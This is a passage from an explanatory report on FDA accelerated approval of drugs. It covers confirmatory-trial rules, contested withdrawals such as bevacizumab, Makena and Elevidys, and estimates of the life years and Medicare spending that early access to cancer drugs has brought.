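- The company has started enrolling patients.

Enrolling a single patient would satisfy the last test, but the second is more demanding. The FDA will look at how many patients and hospitals have joined and how quickly more are joining, and it expects the company to propose benchmarks in advance. Patients in a preliminary dose-finding phase do not count. Citeline notes that the draft does not specify what share of patients must have enrolled by approval, which leaves the FDA a lot of discretion. If the FDA expects recruitment to be especially hard once the drug is on sale, it may require the company to finish enrolling before approval.

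The draft also allows exceptions. A trial of a drug for an infectious disease may have to wait for an outbreak, and a company developing a drug for a very rare disease may be unable to start its trial before approval. Elamipretide seems to fit the second exception. But recruitment after approval is hardest for small companies and rare diseases, so the exceptions may cover many of the trials that most need an early start. However, RAPS's *Accelerated approval* reports that under the December draft, the FDA will not consider accelerated approval if a proper trial of the drug's clinical benefit is not feasible at all.

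In separate guidance for cancer drugs, the FDA prefers randomised trials to single-group studies, even for the initial accelerated approval. It encourages companies to use one randomised trial for both accelerated approval and the later confirmation of benefit. The investigators first compare tumour response or progression between the groups, and the company applies for accelerated approval using this result. They then follow the same patients for longer to measure survival or another clinical benefit. Most or all of the patients have already joined the trial by the time the drug goes on sale.

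This design solves much of the recruitment problem and improves the early evidence. But a randomised trial needs more patients than a single-group study and takes longer to set up, so patients may wait longer for a drug that works. The FDA still accepts single-group studies in some circumstances, which is sensible when a disease is rare and the drug shrinks most patients' tumours.

### What has changed by late 2026

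The FDA continues to grant accelerated approvals to cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials are already running. *November FDA Approvals Bring New Options Across 5 Cancers* (McCormick, 2026) describes a recent example, an injectable form of amivantamab for advanced head and neck cancer. Tumours shrank in 42% of patients in the trial behind the approval, and the confirmatory trial is ongoing. Such approvals would not have been unusual before the reform, since most of the cancer drugs that Tibau and colleagues studied had started their confirmatory trials by the time of approval.

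Companies and insurers both like the new requirement, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Insurers had long complained about late evidence, and companies find it easier to recruit patients before a drug goes on sale. However, the FDA still listed its guidance defining "under way" as a draft in May 2026, and even final guidance would not legally bind companies or the agency.

The early record was mixed. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* covers 52 accelerated approvals of drugs that the FDA had singled out as especially promising. In January 2024, companies had not started the required trials for 7 of them. About half of these 7 approvals were little more than a year old, so some must have come after the reform, when the FDA could have insisted that the trials start earlier.

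It is too soon to know whether companies now finish their trials faster. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the FDA typically allowed 3.5 years for a trial, and 5.8 years or more for a quarter of them. If deadlines have stayed similar, many trials from the first year after the reform are only now coming due, and some will not be due until about 2029. Researchers will also have to separate the law's effect from the improvement in cancer trials that began before it.

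The law requires companies to verify clinical benefit, but the FDA still decides which endpoints count as verification, and it can continue to accept progression-free survival. If it does, the reform could speed up conversion to regular approval without patients learning any sooner whether the drugs help them live longer.

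## What happens when a confirmatory trial fails?

When a confirmatory trial fails, the company usually gives up the approval after talks with the FDA. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, companies have contested only three proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval, and they lost all three. But the FDA does not have to propose a withdrawal after a failed trial, and some drugs whose trials failed have stayed on sale.

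| Drug and use | Basis for accelerated approval | Confirmatory result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bevacizumab, breast cancer | Progression-free survival, 2008 | Smaller delay in progression, no survival gain | Withdrawn 2011, 11 months after the FDA's proposal |
| Makena, preterm birth | Fewer births before 37 weeks, 2011 | No effect on births or babies' health | Withdrawn 2023, 30 months after the proposal |
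| Melphalan flufenamide, multiple myeloma | Response rate, 2021 | Trend towards shorter survival | Withdrawn 2024, 7 months after the proposal |
| Obeticholic acid, liver disease | Liver enzyme in the blood, 2016 | No fewer deaths or transplants | Withdrawn 2025, at the FDA's request |
| Eteplirsen, Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Dystrophin, 2016 | None yet | Still on sale |
| Golodirsen and casimersen, Duchenne | Dystrophin, 2019 and 2021 | No significant effect on stair climbing | Still on sale, FDA decision due February 2027 |
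| Elevidys, Duchenne | Miniature dystrophin, 2023 | No significant effect on movement | Converted 2024, restricted 2025 |

### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. The FDA had already approved it for colorectal cancer when Genentech sought approval for metastatic breast cancer, based on a randomised trial called E2100. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) reports that adding bevacizumab to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel extended median progression-free survival by 5.5 months and raised the response rate from 22.2% to 48.9%, but did not significantly extend overall survival. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, partly because they questioned whether slower progression was a benefit if women neither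 lived longer nor felt better. The FDA granted accelerated approval anyway in February 2008, because the effect on progression was large.

The two confirmatory trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*, set out the results:

| Trial | Women | Chemotherapy | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio, death |
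|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | 722 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| AVADO | 736 | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| RIBBON-1 | 622 | Taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| RIBBON-1 | 615 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Bevacizumab significantly delayed progression in every comparison, although Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that the confirmatory trials found no such effect. The trials still failed because the FDA had told Genentech that it needed to see either a delay as large as the one in E2100 or longer survival, and they showed neither. Severe, life-threatening or fatal side effects occurred in 37% of women on bevacizumab, compared with 23% on chemotherapy alone.

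E2100 probably exaggerated the benefit. Investigators stopped it early, after 357 of the 546 planned events, and a trial stopped early because its results look good is more likely to have been stopped when chance was inflating them. Some of bevacizumab's defenders argued instead that the drug worked especially well with paclitaxel. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* describes a later trial of the same combination, in which median progression-free survival was 11.0 months with bevacizumab and 8.8 months without it. That 2.2-month gain is much closer to the gains in the confirmatory trials than to the gain in E2100.

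In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 to withdraw bevacizumab's breast cancer indication, and in December the FDA proposed to do so. Genentech demanded a hearing. About 17,000 women with advanced breast cancer were taking the drug, and analysts estimated that Genentech could lose nearly $1 billion in sales. The FDA received around 450 public submissions, mostly from people who believed that the drug had helped them or someone close to them. Some survivors at the hearing in June 2011 called themselves "super-responders".

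Pazdur had already answered this argument in his memo. All these women were also taking chemotherapy, so neither they nor their doctors could tell which drug had helped. Some women might well benefit more than average, but no trial had shown that such a group existed or how doctors could recognise them. A speaker from a cancer survivors' group pointed out that the testimony was also one-sided. She knew of one woman who had bled severely and another who had had a brain haemorrhage, and "those people don't come to testify".

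The advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the breast cancer indication on 18 November 2011. Bevacizumab remained on sale for other cancers, and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer because they may prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved. Medicare said it would keep paying for that use. A national group of cancer centres voted 24 to 0, with one abstention, to keep recommending the drug in combination with paclitaxel, although nine of the 27 members of the group's breast cancer panel had received financial support from Genentech.

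By the time of the final decision, use of the drug for breast cancer had fallen by 63% in a sample of 122 American cancer practices. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) summarises a more recent study of other cancer drugs, which also found that use fell after a negative confirmatory trial. So publishing a negative result quickly can protect patients even if formal withdrawal takes a year.

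### Makena for preterm birth

Makena is a synthetic hormone that doctors injected weekly into pregnant women who had previously had a preterm birth. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* describes the trial behind its approval, in which 463 women received the hormone or a placebo. Of the women given the hormone, 36.3% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those given the placebo. The FDA treated birth before 37 weeks as an intermediate clinical endpoint, judged that reducing it was reasonably likely to predict healthier babies, and approved Makena in 2011.

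The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, was nearly four times larger. It measured births before 35 weeks, according to *Progesterone Exposure in Pregnancy, Obstetric Stabilization, and Developmental Outcomes*. These occurred in 11% of women on the hormone and 11.5% on placebo. Complications in newborns were no less common with the hormone (5.6%) than with placebo (5.0%). Makena therefore improved neither the clinical endpoint nor the measurement that was supposed to predict it.

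PROLONG had enrolled a somewhat different population from the first trial. Only 22% of the women were from the United States, while 61% were from Russia and Ukraine, and some of the main risk factors were uncommon among participants. Investigators had struggled to recruit women in the United States because Makena was already part of standard care there. Accelerated approval had therefore weakened the confirmatory trial and given Makena's defenders a plausible reason to dismiss its result.

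The FDA states in *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* that differences in the women's race, country and other characteristics did not account for the two trials' different results. It found no benefit in women at low, medium or high risk. The drug had seemed to work in both Black and non-Black women in the first trial, but it worked in neither group in the second.

The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer, Covis, requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and the FDA announced its final decision to withdraw approval in April 2023. The drug was the only one approved to prevent preterm birth, so the decision left no approved treatment for a problem that is more common among Black women in the United States. Mark Hudak, a paediatrician on the advisory panel, saw this disparity as a reason to withdraw the drug. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes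 him as saying it would be unfair to expose "especially vulnerable populations to an ineffective therapy". The FDA also reasoned that no level of risk is justified when a drug has no demonstrated benefit.

### Melphalan flufenamide and the faster procedure

The 2022 reform law replaced the formal hearing with a shorter process. The company can meet the commissioner or a deputy, appeal in writing, and ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the matter. The public can also comment.

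The FDA first used this procedure on melphalan flufenamide, which Oncopeptides sold as Pepaxto. In February 2021 the agency had approved it for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had already received at least four treatments. The confirmatory trial, OCEAN, compared it with an existing drug, pomalidomide, and found a trend towards shorter survival with melphalan flufenamide. Oncopeptides took the drug off the American market 239 days after its approval, the shortest such interval up to then, according to Pink Sheet's *Istodax's Lymphoma Accelerated Approval Indication Falls Victim To Failed Confirmatory Trial*.

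The company still contested the formal withdrawal, which the FDA completed in February 2024, seven months after proposing it. This was much faster than Makena's withdrawal, but it was an easy test of the new procedure. The trial had raised a concern about deaths, and AHA's *FDA withdraws accelerated approval of myeloma drug* notes that the drug was not on sale in the United States at the time. The FDA has not yet used the new procedure to complete a contested withdrawal of a drug in use by thousands of patients, as bevacizumab was when the agency proposed to withdraw it.

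### Obeticholic acid

In 2016 the FDA approved obeticholic acid, which Intercept sold as Ocaliva, for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. It did so because the drug lowered a liver enzyme that tends to be higher in patients who do worse. The confirmatory trial did not show that the drug reduced deaths, liver transplants or other serious outcomes.

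Intercept also compared patients on the drug with untreated patients from medical records, and in that comparison the drug did seem to help. Kaltenboeck and colleagues therefore describe the evidence as ambiguous, but the trial deserves more weight because only it compared randomised groups.

In 2024 an advisory committee voted that the evidence did not support regular approval. The FDA refused to grant regular approval but left the accelerated approval in place, so patients could keep taking a drug that had failed its trial. European regulators revoked their own approval that year. In 2025, after earlier cases of serious liver injury, the FDA found further safety problems and asked Intercept to withdraw the drug, and Intercept agreed. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a survey by a software vendor, dates the formal withdrawal to 24 November 2025.

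### Eteplirsen and less than 1% of normal dystrophin

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres, and they lose the ability to walk and eventually to breathe unaided. Sarepta's drug eteplirsen makes cells skip a section of the faulty gene and produce a shortened form of dystrophin. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, also have shortened dystrophin, typically at 10–50% of the normal level, which suggested that even partial replacement might help.

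Key FDA staff thought that a dystrophin level of at least 10% of normal would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and other research suggested 15%. In Sarepta's trials, eteplirsen produced less than 1%, and patients did no better on a six-minute walking test. Researchers had no set of trials from which to calculate a surrogate threshold effect, as they later did for bone density, but all the available evidence suggested a threshold at least ten times higher than the level eteplirsen produced. The FDA approved the drug in September 2016 despite sharp disagreement among its staff.

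Ten years later, eteplirsen is still on sale without a confirmatory result, although its label states that continued approval may depend on one. The FDA could withdraw the drug for lack of diligence in conducting the trial, but it has not.

Sarepta has two similar drugs for boys with different mutations, golodirsen (Vyondys 53) and casimersen (Amondys 45). Their joint confirmatory trial, ESSENCE, enrolled 225 boys aged 6 to 13, according to Pharmacally's *Sarepta Plans sNDA Submissions for Full Approval of DMD Therapies AMONDYS 45*. The main endpoint was how fast the boys could climb four steps after 96 weeks. NeurologyLive (2026) reports that boys on the drugs climbed 0.06 steps per second faster than boys on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.309). The main secondary measures showed no significant benefit either.

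Sarepta announced this result in November 2025 and blamed the pandemic, during which some boys had missed several doses in a row. BriefGlance's *Sarepta Seeks Traditional FDA Approval for DMD Therapies Amid Conflicting Trial Data* gives the company's later analysis, in which leaving out 23 affected participants raised the difference from 0.06 to 0.12 steps per second (P = 0.050). Missed doses are a real problem, but they do not seem to explain this change. If the 23 boys had gained nothing from treatment, including them would have lowered the difference only from 0.12 to about 0.11. To lower it to 0.06, the treated boys among the 23 must have done much worse than those on placebo, which looks more like chance than an effect of missed doses.

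The FDA has accepted Sarepta's applications to convert both approvals to regular ones and plans to decide by 28 February 2027. Sarepta is also submitting studies of patients in ordinary care, which have the same weakness as Intercept's comparison. BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure* points out that the FDA could withdraw the drugs if it refuses to convert the approvals. Sarepta has a lot to lose, having earned $228.6 million from eteplirsen, golodirsen and casimersen in the first quarter of 2026 (Sarepta, 2026).

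### Elevidys: regular approval after a failed trial

Sarepta's Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy that makes muscle cells produce a miniature form of dystrophin. It already had accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds when its confirmatory trial, EMBARK, missed its main endpoint. After a year, boys given Elevidys had improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys given placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant.

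Some secondary measures looked better, including how quickly boys could stand up and how fast they could walk or run ten metres. Parents and patient groups argued that these abilities matter in daily life, which is surely right. But the investigators had not designed the trial to draw conclusions from secondary measures, and when a trial has many of them, some will often look good by chance.

In June 2024 the FDA converted Elevidys to regular approval for patients aged four and over who could still walk, and granted accelerated approval for those who could not. According to *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026), three review teams and two senior officials had advised against the decision and considered the secondary findings "possibly due to chance". The FDA did not require another placebo-controlled trial. In early 2026 a witness before Congress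 still cited the conversion of Elevidys, among other drugs, as evidence that accelerated approval works.

In mid-2025 the FDA received reports that two patients who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Sarepta's treatment. The agency, under new leaders, asked Sarepta to stop all shipments instead of using the FDA's withdrawal procedure. Families protested, and the FDA soon allowed treatment again for patients who could walk. In November it added a prominent warning about liver failure, removed the indication for patients who could not walk, and required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year. IntuitionLabs dates the formal withdrawal of that indication to January 2026.

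Elevidys remains on sale for patients who can walk, although its sales are declining, according to Fidler (2026) in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*. Sarepta is still enrolling patients in another study of the therapy and expects 12-week results in early 2027.

The FDA tolerated the failure of both obeticholic acid and Elevidys to show benefit, then acted when it saw evidence of harm. One reason may be that harm is easier to see than a lack of benefit. If a boy dies of liver failure soon after treatment, his doctors will suspect the drug. But they can't tell from one patient that a drug does nothing, because the disease progresses at different speeds in different people.

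### Cancer withdrawals since 1999

The FDA has been much more willing to withdraw cancer approvals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 6 withdrawals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. The FDA's own list, *Withdrawn*, shows a slightly different pattern. The first withdrawal was in 2011, and 1999 is the year the FDA approved the oldest of the drugs. There were six withdrawals from 2011 to 2013, none in the next six years, and 25 between February 2020 and November 2024.

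Sixteen of those 25 came before Congress passed the reform law in December 2022, so the new powers cannot explain most of the increase. A more likely cause is the FDA cancer centre's review of approvals whose confirmatory trials had failed to show a benefit. *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* (Mezher, 2021) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb, AstraZeneca, Merck and Roche each gave up an indication within about three months. All four drugs were still approved for other cancers.

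Withdrawals have also become faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite figures from Jenei, Hahn and colleagues in which the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–24. Like the conversion times from the same source, these figures leave out the slow cases among recent approvals. Grouping the FDA's list by year of withdrawal gives a median of 8.9 years for the six early cases and 3.6 years for the 25 later ones. This grouping also exaggerates the change, because the FDA had granted so many approvals in the few years before the later withdrawals. But several early cases took more than eight years, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

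Most accelerated cancer approvals that reach a decision are still converted to regular approval. BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) reports 124 conversions and 31 withdrawals.

### Failures in 2026

The FDA withdrew the lymphoma indication for selinexor (Xpovio) in April 2026, after a year in which no cancer indications were withdrawn. In June it formally withdrew both indications for tazemetostat (Tazverik). Ipsen, the manufacturer, had stopped selling tazemetostat in March because some patients in the confirmatory trial had developed new blood cancers.

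The clearest recent failure of a surrogate is adagrasib for colorectal cancer. Adagrasib blocks the protein made by a mutated gene, KRAS G12C. In June 2024 the FDA granted accelerated approval for its use with another drug, cetuximab, in patients who had already had standard chemotherapy, because it had shrunk many patients' tumours. The confirmatory trial, KRYSTAL-10, compared the combination with chemotherapy in 461 patients who had received only one earlier treatment. CancerNetwork's *FDA Withdraws Adagrasib/Cetuximab Approval in KRAS G12C-Mutated CRC* (2026) gives the results:

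| | Adagrasib and cetuximab | Chemotherapy | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 47% | 16% | |
| Median progression-free survival | 7.5 months | 8.1 months | 0.89 (0.71 to 1.13) |
| Median overall survival | 21.6 months | 21.7 months | 0.83 (0.67 to 1.03) |

The combination shrank tumours in almost three times as many patients but did not significantly delay progression or death. Investigators presented these results in early July 2026, and the withdrawal took effect on 1 September. Adagrasib keeps its accelerated approval for lung cancer, the more important market for its manufacturer, Bristol Myers Squibb.

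The decision was quick, but the trial was hard to interpret. In ESMO Daily Reporter's *Adagrasib plus cetuximab fails to outperform chemotherapy in KRAS G12C-mutated metastatic colorectal* (2026), Per Pfeiffer of the University of Southern Denmark says he would have expected patients on chemotherapy to live for 12–14 months, but they lived for almost 22. Thirty per cent of them later received a drug against the same mutation, which may have hidden a survival benefit. But this later treatment cannot explain why the disease progressed at similar times in the two groups. Severe side effects were less common with the combination than with chemotherapy (46% of patients against 55%), so some patients might reasonably have preferred the combination. If the FDA had applied the flexibility it showed with Elevidys, it could have found arguments for keeping adagrasib.

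Other cases are unresolved. In June 2026 Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced that lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) did not prolong survival in its confirmatory trial for small-cell lung cancer. An earlier trial had also failed to show a survival benefit. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA had not announced a decision by 1 August. The agency can also ask for a new trial, as it did when it refused to convert the accelerated approval of sotorasib (Lumakras), a drug against KRAS G12C, to full approval. Amgen has until February 2028 to complete the new trial, and patients can take the drug in the meantime.

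### Should a drug stay on sale after its trial fails?

A company has less reason to fight a withdrawal if it can keep selling the drug for other uses. Merck, Roche and the others could give up one indication and keep the rest, whereas Covis and Oncopeptides stood to lose a whole product. Bevacizumab is an exception, presumably because its sales for breast cancer were so large.

Patients also lose more from a withdrawal when the drug has only one approved use. After the FDA withdrew bevacizumab's breast cancer indication, doctors could still prescribe it, though not every insurer would pay. If the agency withdrew eteplirsen, families could lose access altogether. *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy is bucking* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, October 2026) profiled Billy Ellsworth, a long-term eteplirsen patient who has done better than most people with his disease. Nobody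 can know how he would have done without the drug, but a patient in his position would understandably not want to stop taking it.

Patients have a good statistical argument for flexibility as well. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working before its confirmatory trial, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit if one exists. An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. If the trial finds no significant benefit, the chance that the drug works is:

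(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.975) ≈ 17%

If the trial was so small that it had only a 50% chance of detecting the benefit, the calculation gives a 34% chance that the drug works despite the failure. Trials in rare diseases are often small, and a boy with Duchenne does not regain the muscle he loses while waiting for better evidence. If a drug is safe and the disease is fatal with no other treatment, a one-in-three chance of benefit may be worth taking.

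Many of the companies, insurers and patient groups that Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed accept some flexibility when a trial is ambiguous. They worry that the FDA might otherwise approve drugs on safety alone. Insurers might then refuse to pay, and companies would have little reason to find out whether their drugs work. A slower process also gives patients time to object and plan, unlike the sudden halt to Elevidys shipments.

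Critics reply that the FDA accepts weak evidence at the start only because it can remove the drug later. If a drug can stay on sale after a failed trial, accelerated approval becomes permanent approval on an unproven surrogate. Accepting the statistical argument could also reward companies for running small trials, because a negative result from a small trial is easier to dismiss and the company has a large say in the trial's size. Meanwhile, patients bear the side effects, and insurers and taxpayers pay for a drug that probably does not work. Elevidys cost $3.2 million per patient when it went on sale.

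Allowing more time makes sense when a trial was too small or badly disrupted, if the FDA also requires a better trial with a firm deadline, as it did with sotorasib. Granting regular approval, as the FDA did with Elevidys, is much harder to justify because it removes the duty to resolve the doubt. Vitry and colleagues suggest that withdrawals would be easier to accept if patients acknowledged before starting treatment that a drug's approval is conditional. The FDA's newer guidance takes a step in this direction by requiring labels to describe the uncertainty about benefit.

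A drug that has been withdrawn can be approved again if later trials show that it works. GSK's myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin (Blenrep) lost its accelerated approval in February 2023, after it did no better than existing treatment in a trial. The company then tested it in combination with other drugs, and the combination did better than standard treatment. AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology* reports that the FDA approved the drug again in late 2025.

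## Has early access done patients more good than harm?

Withdrawing failed drugs limits the harm from accelerated approval, but whether the programme has helped patients overall also depends on how much they gain from the drugs that work. The most detailed estimates, which are for cancer, suggest that early access has added more years of life than it has taken away. But a few drugs account for most of the gain, and many patients took drugs that trials have not shown to prolong life.

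### Three successes and the cost of waiting

Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit the programme with early access to HIV drugs, imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia, and pembrolizumab (Keytruda), which helps the immune system attack tumours. Merck, which makes pembrolizumab, says accelerated approval brought the drug to patients about three years sooner. Patterson and colleagues note in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024) that the FDA gives a similar figure for cancer drugs in general, a median of 3.1 years. They work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund.

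If a drug works, patients who die before it goes on sale lose whatever time it would have given them. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates this loss by multiplying a drug's median survival gain by the number of patients who could take it each year. Nivolumab, which works much like pembrolizumab, adds 0.27 years for patients with one type of lung cancer, and about 45,000 North Americans a year could take it, so about 12,000 life years would be lost for each year of delay. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that every eligible patient gets the drug. If only a quarter did, the loss would be about 3,000 life years.

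The 3.1-year figure probably overstates the time saved for drugs that companies would have developed anyway. Tibau and colleagues found the same median time between accelerated approval and conversion, so the FDA seems to have assumed that each drug would otherwise have reached the market on the day it converted. A company that could not sell its drug in the meantime would have had more reason to hurry and an easier time recruiting patients. But because long trials deter companies from investing, some drugs might never have reached the market.

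### What Medicare patients gained

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated the life years gained and the money spent in Medicare. The FDA granted accelerated approval for 97 cancer indications from 2012 to 2020, and they studied the 90 with spending data. They counted patients who started a drug between its accelerated approval and its conversion or withdrawal, or the end of 2020 if that came first.

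Medicare publishes how many people take each drug, but not what they take it for. Naci and colleagues therefore used a private insurer's claims to estimate how many users were new to the drug and had the relevant cancer. In 2013, for example, Medicare reported 645 users of the lymphoma drug brentuximab vedotin. That figure covered only the 72% of beneficiaries in the government-run part of the programme, so the full number was about 896. About 85% were new users, and half of those took the drug for the indication with accelerated approval, which gives 381 patients.

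The next step was to estimate how much longer these patients lived. For each indication, the researchers took the median survival with the drug and with the control treatment from the latest trial results. They then assumed that patients die at a constant rate:

share alive after t months = 0.5^(t ÷ median survival)

Suppose death rates are constant and median survival is 12 months with the control treatment and 16 months with the drug. After a year, 50% of control patients and 59% of patients on the drug are alive. Adding up the difference month by month gives an average gain of 1.9 months over two years, or 5.8 months if the calculation continues until everyone has died. Naci and colleagues stopped counting at the end of 2022, so they included only part of the gain for patients who started treatment late in the study. Assuming a constant death rate may also understate the benefit of drugs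 like pembrolizumab, because some patients live far longer than the median suggests.

Other assumptions favoured the drugs. The model counted any survival advantage in a trial, even if it was not statistically significant. If a patient could have been taking a drug for more than one indication, the model assigned the patient to one with a survival benefit. It left out side effects that did not affect survival in the trials. It treated indications without survival data as having no effect.

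An estimated 178,708 patients received early access, and they gained 76,164 life years in total (95% confidence interval 71,520 to 80,658), an average of about five months each. But three approvals accounted for 68.4% of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pembrolizumab with the chemotherapy drugs pemetrexed and carboplatin, also for lung cancer. Patients gained no life years in 41 of the 90 indications and lost life years in four. Pembrolizumab did not succeed in small-cell lung cancer. The FDA approved that indication in June 2019 because tumours shrank, and Merck later withdrew it.

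The confidence interval for the total understates the uncertainty in the melanoma estimate. Nivolumab had three accelerated approvals for melanoma, and the model assigned all of the drug's use to the approval with the largest survival gain.

Patterson and colleagues object to studies that count drugs instead of patients, because doctors may prescribe the good drugs much more often. Among the indications in the Medicare figures, trials had shown a survival benefit for 30%, but 45.3% of patients took a drug for one of these. Indications with no survival benefit also made up a larger share when counted by patients, 48.2% instead of 33%. Counting patients mainly reduces the share for which the effect is unknown, from 37% to 6.5%, because few people took those drugs.

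Early access cost Medicare an estimated $20.1 billion more than the control treatments would have, or $263,371 per life year gained (confidence interval $180,139 to $373,884). The results varied enormously between cancers:

| Cancer | Patients | Life years gained | Extra spending | Spending per life year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 34,965 | about $0.9 billion | $25,947 |
| Lung cancer | 30,501 | 22,286 | $2.0 billion | about $90,000 |
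| Multiple myeloma | 19,455 | 8,159 | $3.1 billion | about $380,000 |
| Breast cancer | 31,245 | 1,648 | $7.4 billion | $4.5 million |
| All 90 indications | 178,708 | 76,164 | $20.1 billion | $263,371 |

Most breast cancer patients with early access took drugs that did not prolong life, even though three of the six indications had a survival benefit. Those three reached a decision after an average of 16.3 months, while the others took 36.4 months. For lymphoma, Medicare spent $2.8 billion and patients lost life years overall.

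### The estimate of 263,000 life years

In April 2024, Ágnes Benedict and colleagues, who worked with the research firm Evidera, published a much larger estimate. They calculated that accelerated approval had given about 911,000 American cancer patients 263,000 extra life years between 2006 and 2022. Johnson & Johnson paid for the study, as the company's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* confirms. The 263,000 figure is unrelated to the $263,371 in the Medicare study, which is the price of a single life year.

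The two studies used similar methods. Benedict and colleagues combined trial results for 69 treatments with data on how many patients took them. According to Johnson & Johnson's *Cancer patients need more time. Accelerated approval helps give them that*, the team counted the benefit between accelerated and full approval and included drugs that companies later withdrew. Their total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 life years, depending on the assumptions.

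The total is larger because Benedict and colleagues counted five times as many patients as the Medicare study. The benefit per patient was smaller, about 3.5 months compared with five. Benedict and colleagues included people of all ages, approvals from six earlier years, and patients who started treatment in 2021 and 2022. Including younger patients can explain only part of the difference in patient numbers, since more than half of Americans diagnosed with cancer are on Medicare. The longer period probably explains much of the rest, but outsiders cannot check the patient numbers because they come from a proprietary database.

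Naci and colleagues also criticise the industry study for excluding 47% of the eligible indications and for using some survival data from non-randomised studies. The trade publication BioCentury, in *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension* (2024), calls the total "far from firm" but "almost certainly an underestimate". It would be an underestimate if the excluded drugs prolonged life on average, but nobody knows whether they did.

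The estimates for breast cancer differ by more than the choice of patients can explain. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology* reports nearly 160,000 life years gained by 233,305 patients, or about eight months each. The Medicare study found a gain of less than three weeks each. The two estimates cover different sets of drugs, with ten therapies in the first and six indications in the second, but a gap this large is still a good reason not to rely on any single total.

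Both main studies also share a weakness. If a drug works, they credit accelerated approval with more life years the longer the confirmatory trial takes, even if the company could have finished it sooner. Naci and colleagues repeated their calculation with early access limited to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. Spending per life year fell to $178,728, because the limit excluded many months in which patients took drugs that did not help them.

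### Why prompt withdrawal matters

A simple invented example shows how much the result depends on withdrawal. Suppose the FDA approves 100 drugs three years early, and 1,000 patients a year take each one. Forty of the drugs add half a year of life per patient, and the other 60 shorten life by a tenth of a year. If the FDA removes the harmful drugs after three years, the totals are:

- Gain: 40 drugs × 3 years × 1,000 patients × 0.5 = 60,000 life years
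- Loss: 60 drugs × 3 years × 1,000 patients × 0.1 = 18,000 life years
- Net gain: 42,000 life years

Early approval is clearly worthwhile here, even though most of the drugs are harmful. But if the 60 harmful drugs stay on sale for nine years, the loss triples to 54,000 life years and the net gain falls to 6,000, and after ten years there is no net gain.

The gain from the good drugs stops growing after three years, because patients would have had them by then anyway. But patients lose another 6,000 life years for each extra year the harmful drugs stay on sale. Nine years is a plausible assumption, since several early withdrawals of cancer drugs took more than eight.

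Prompt withdrawal also lets the FDA take more risks when it approves drugs. If harmful drugs leave the market after three years, early approval helps patients overall as long as more than 17% of the drugs approved work. If harmful drugs stay for nine years, more than 37.5% have to work. A regulator that is slow to withdraw drugs should therefore demand better evidence before approving them.

Real drugs that fail are usually less harmful than the 60 in the example. In the Medicare study, far more indications had no effect on survival than shortened it. Withdrawing a drug that has no effect on survival spares patients its side effects and saves money, but it lengthens their lives only if they switch to something better.

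### Setting the standard of proof by severity

The usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in a trial, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat argue that this limit should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A patient with a deadly disease and no good treatment may lose little by trying a useless drug, but a great deal if the FDA rejects one that works.

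Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in a working paper with the same title, set out the calculation. They choose the size of the trial and the threshold for approval that minimise:

expected harm = ½ × N × c₁ × α + ½ × N × c₂ × β + harm during the trial

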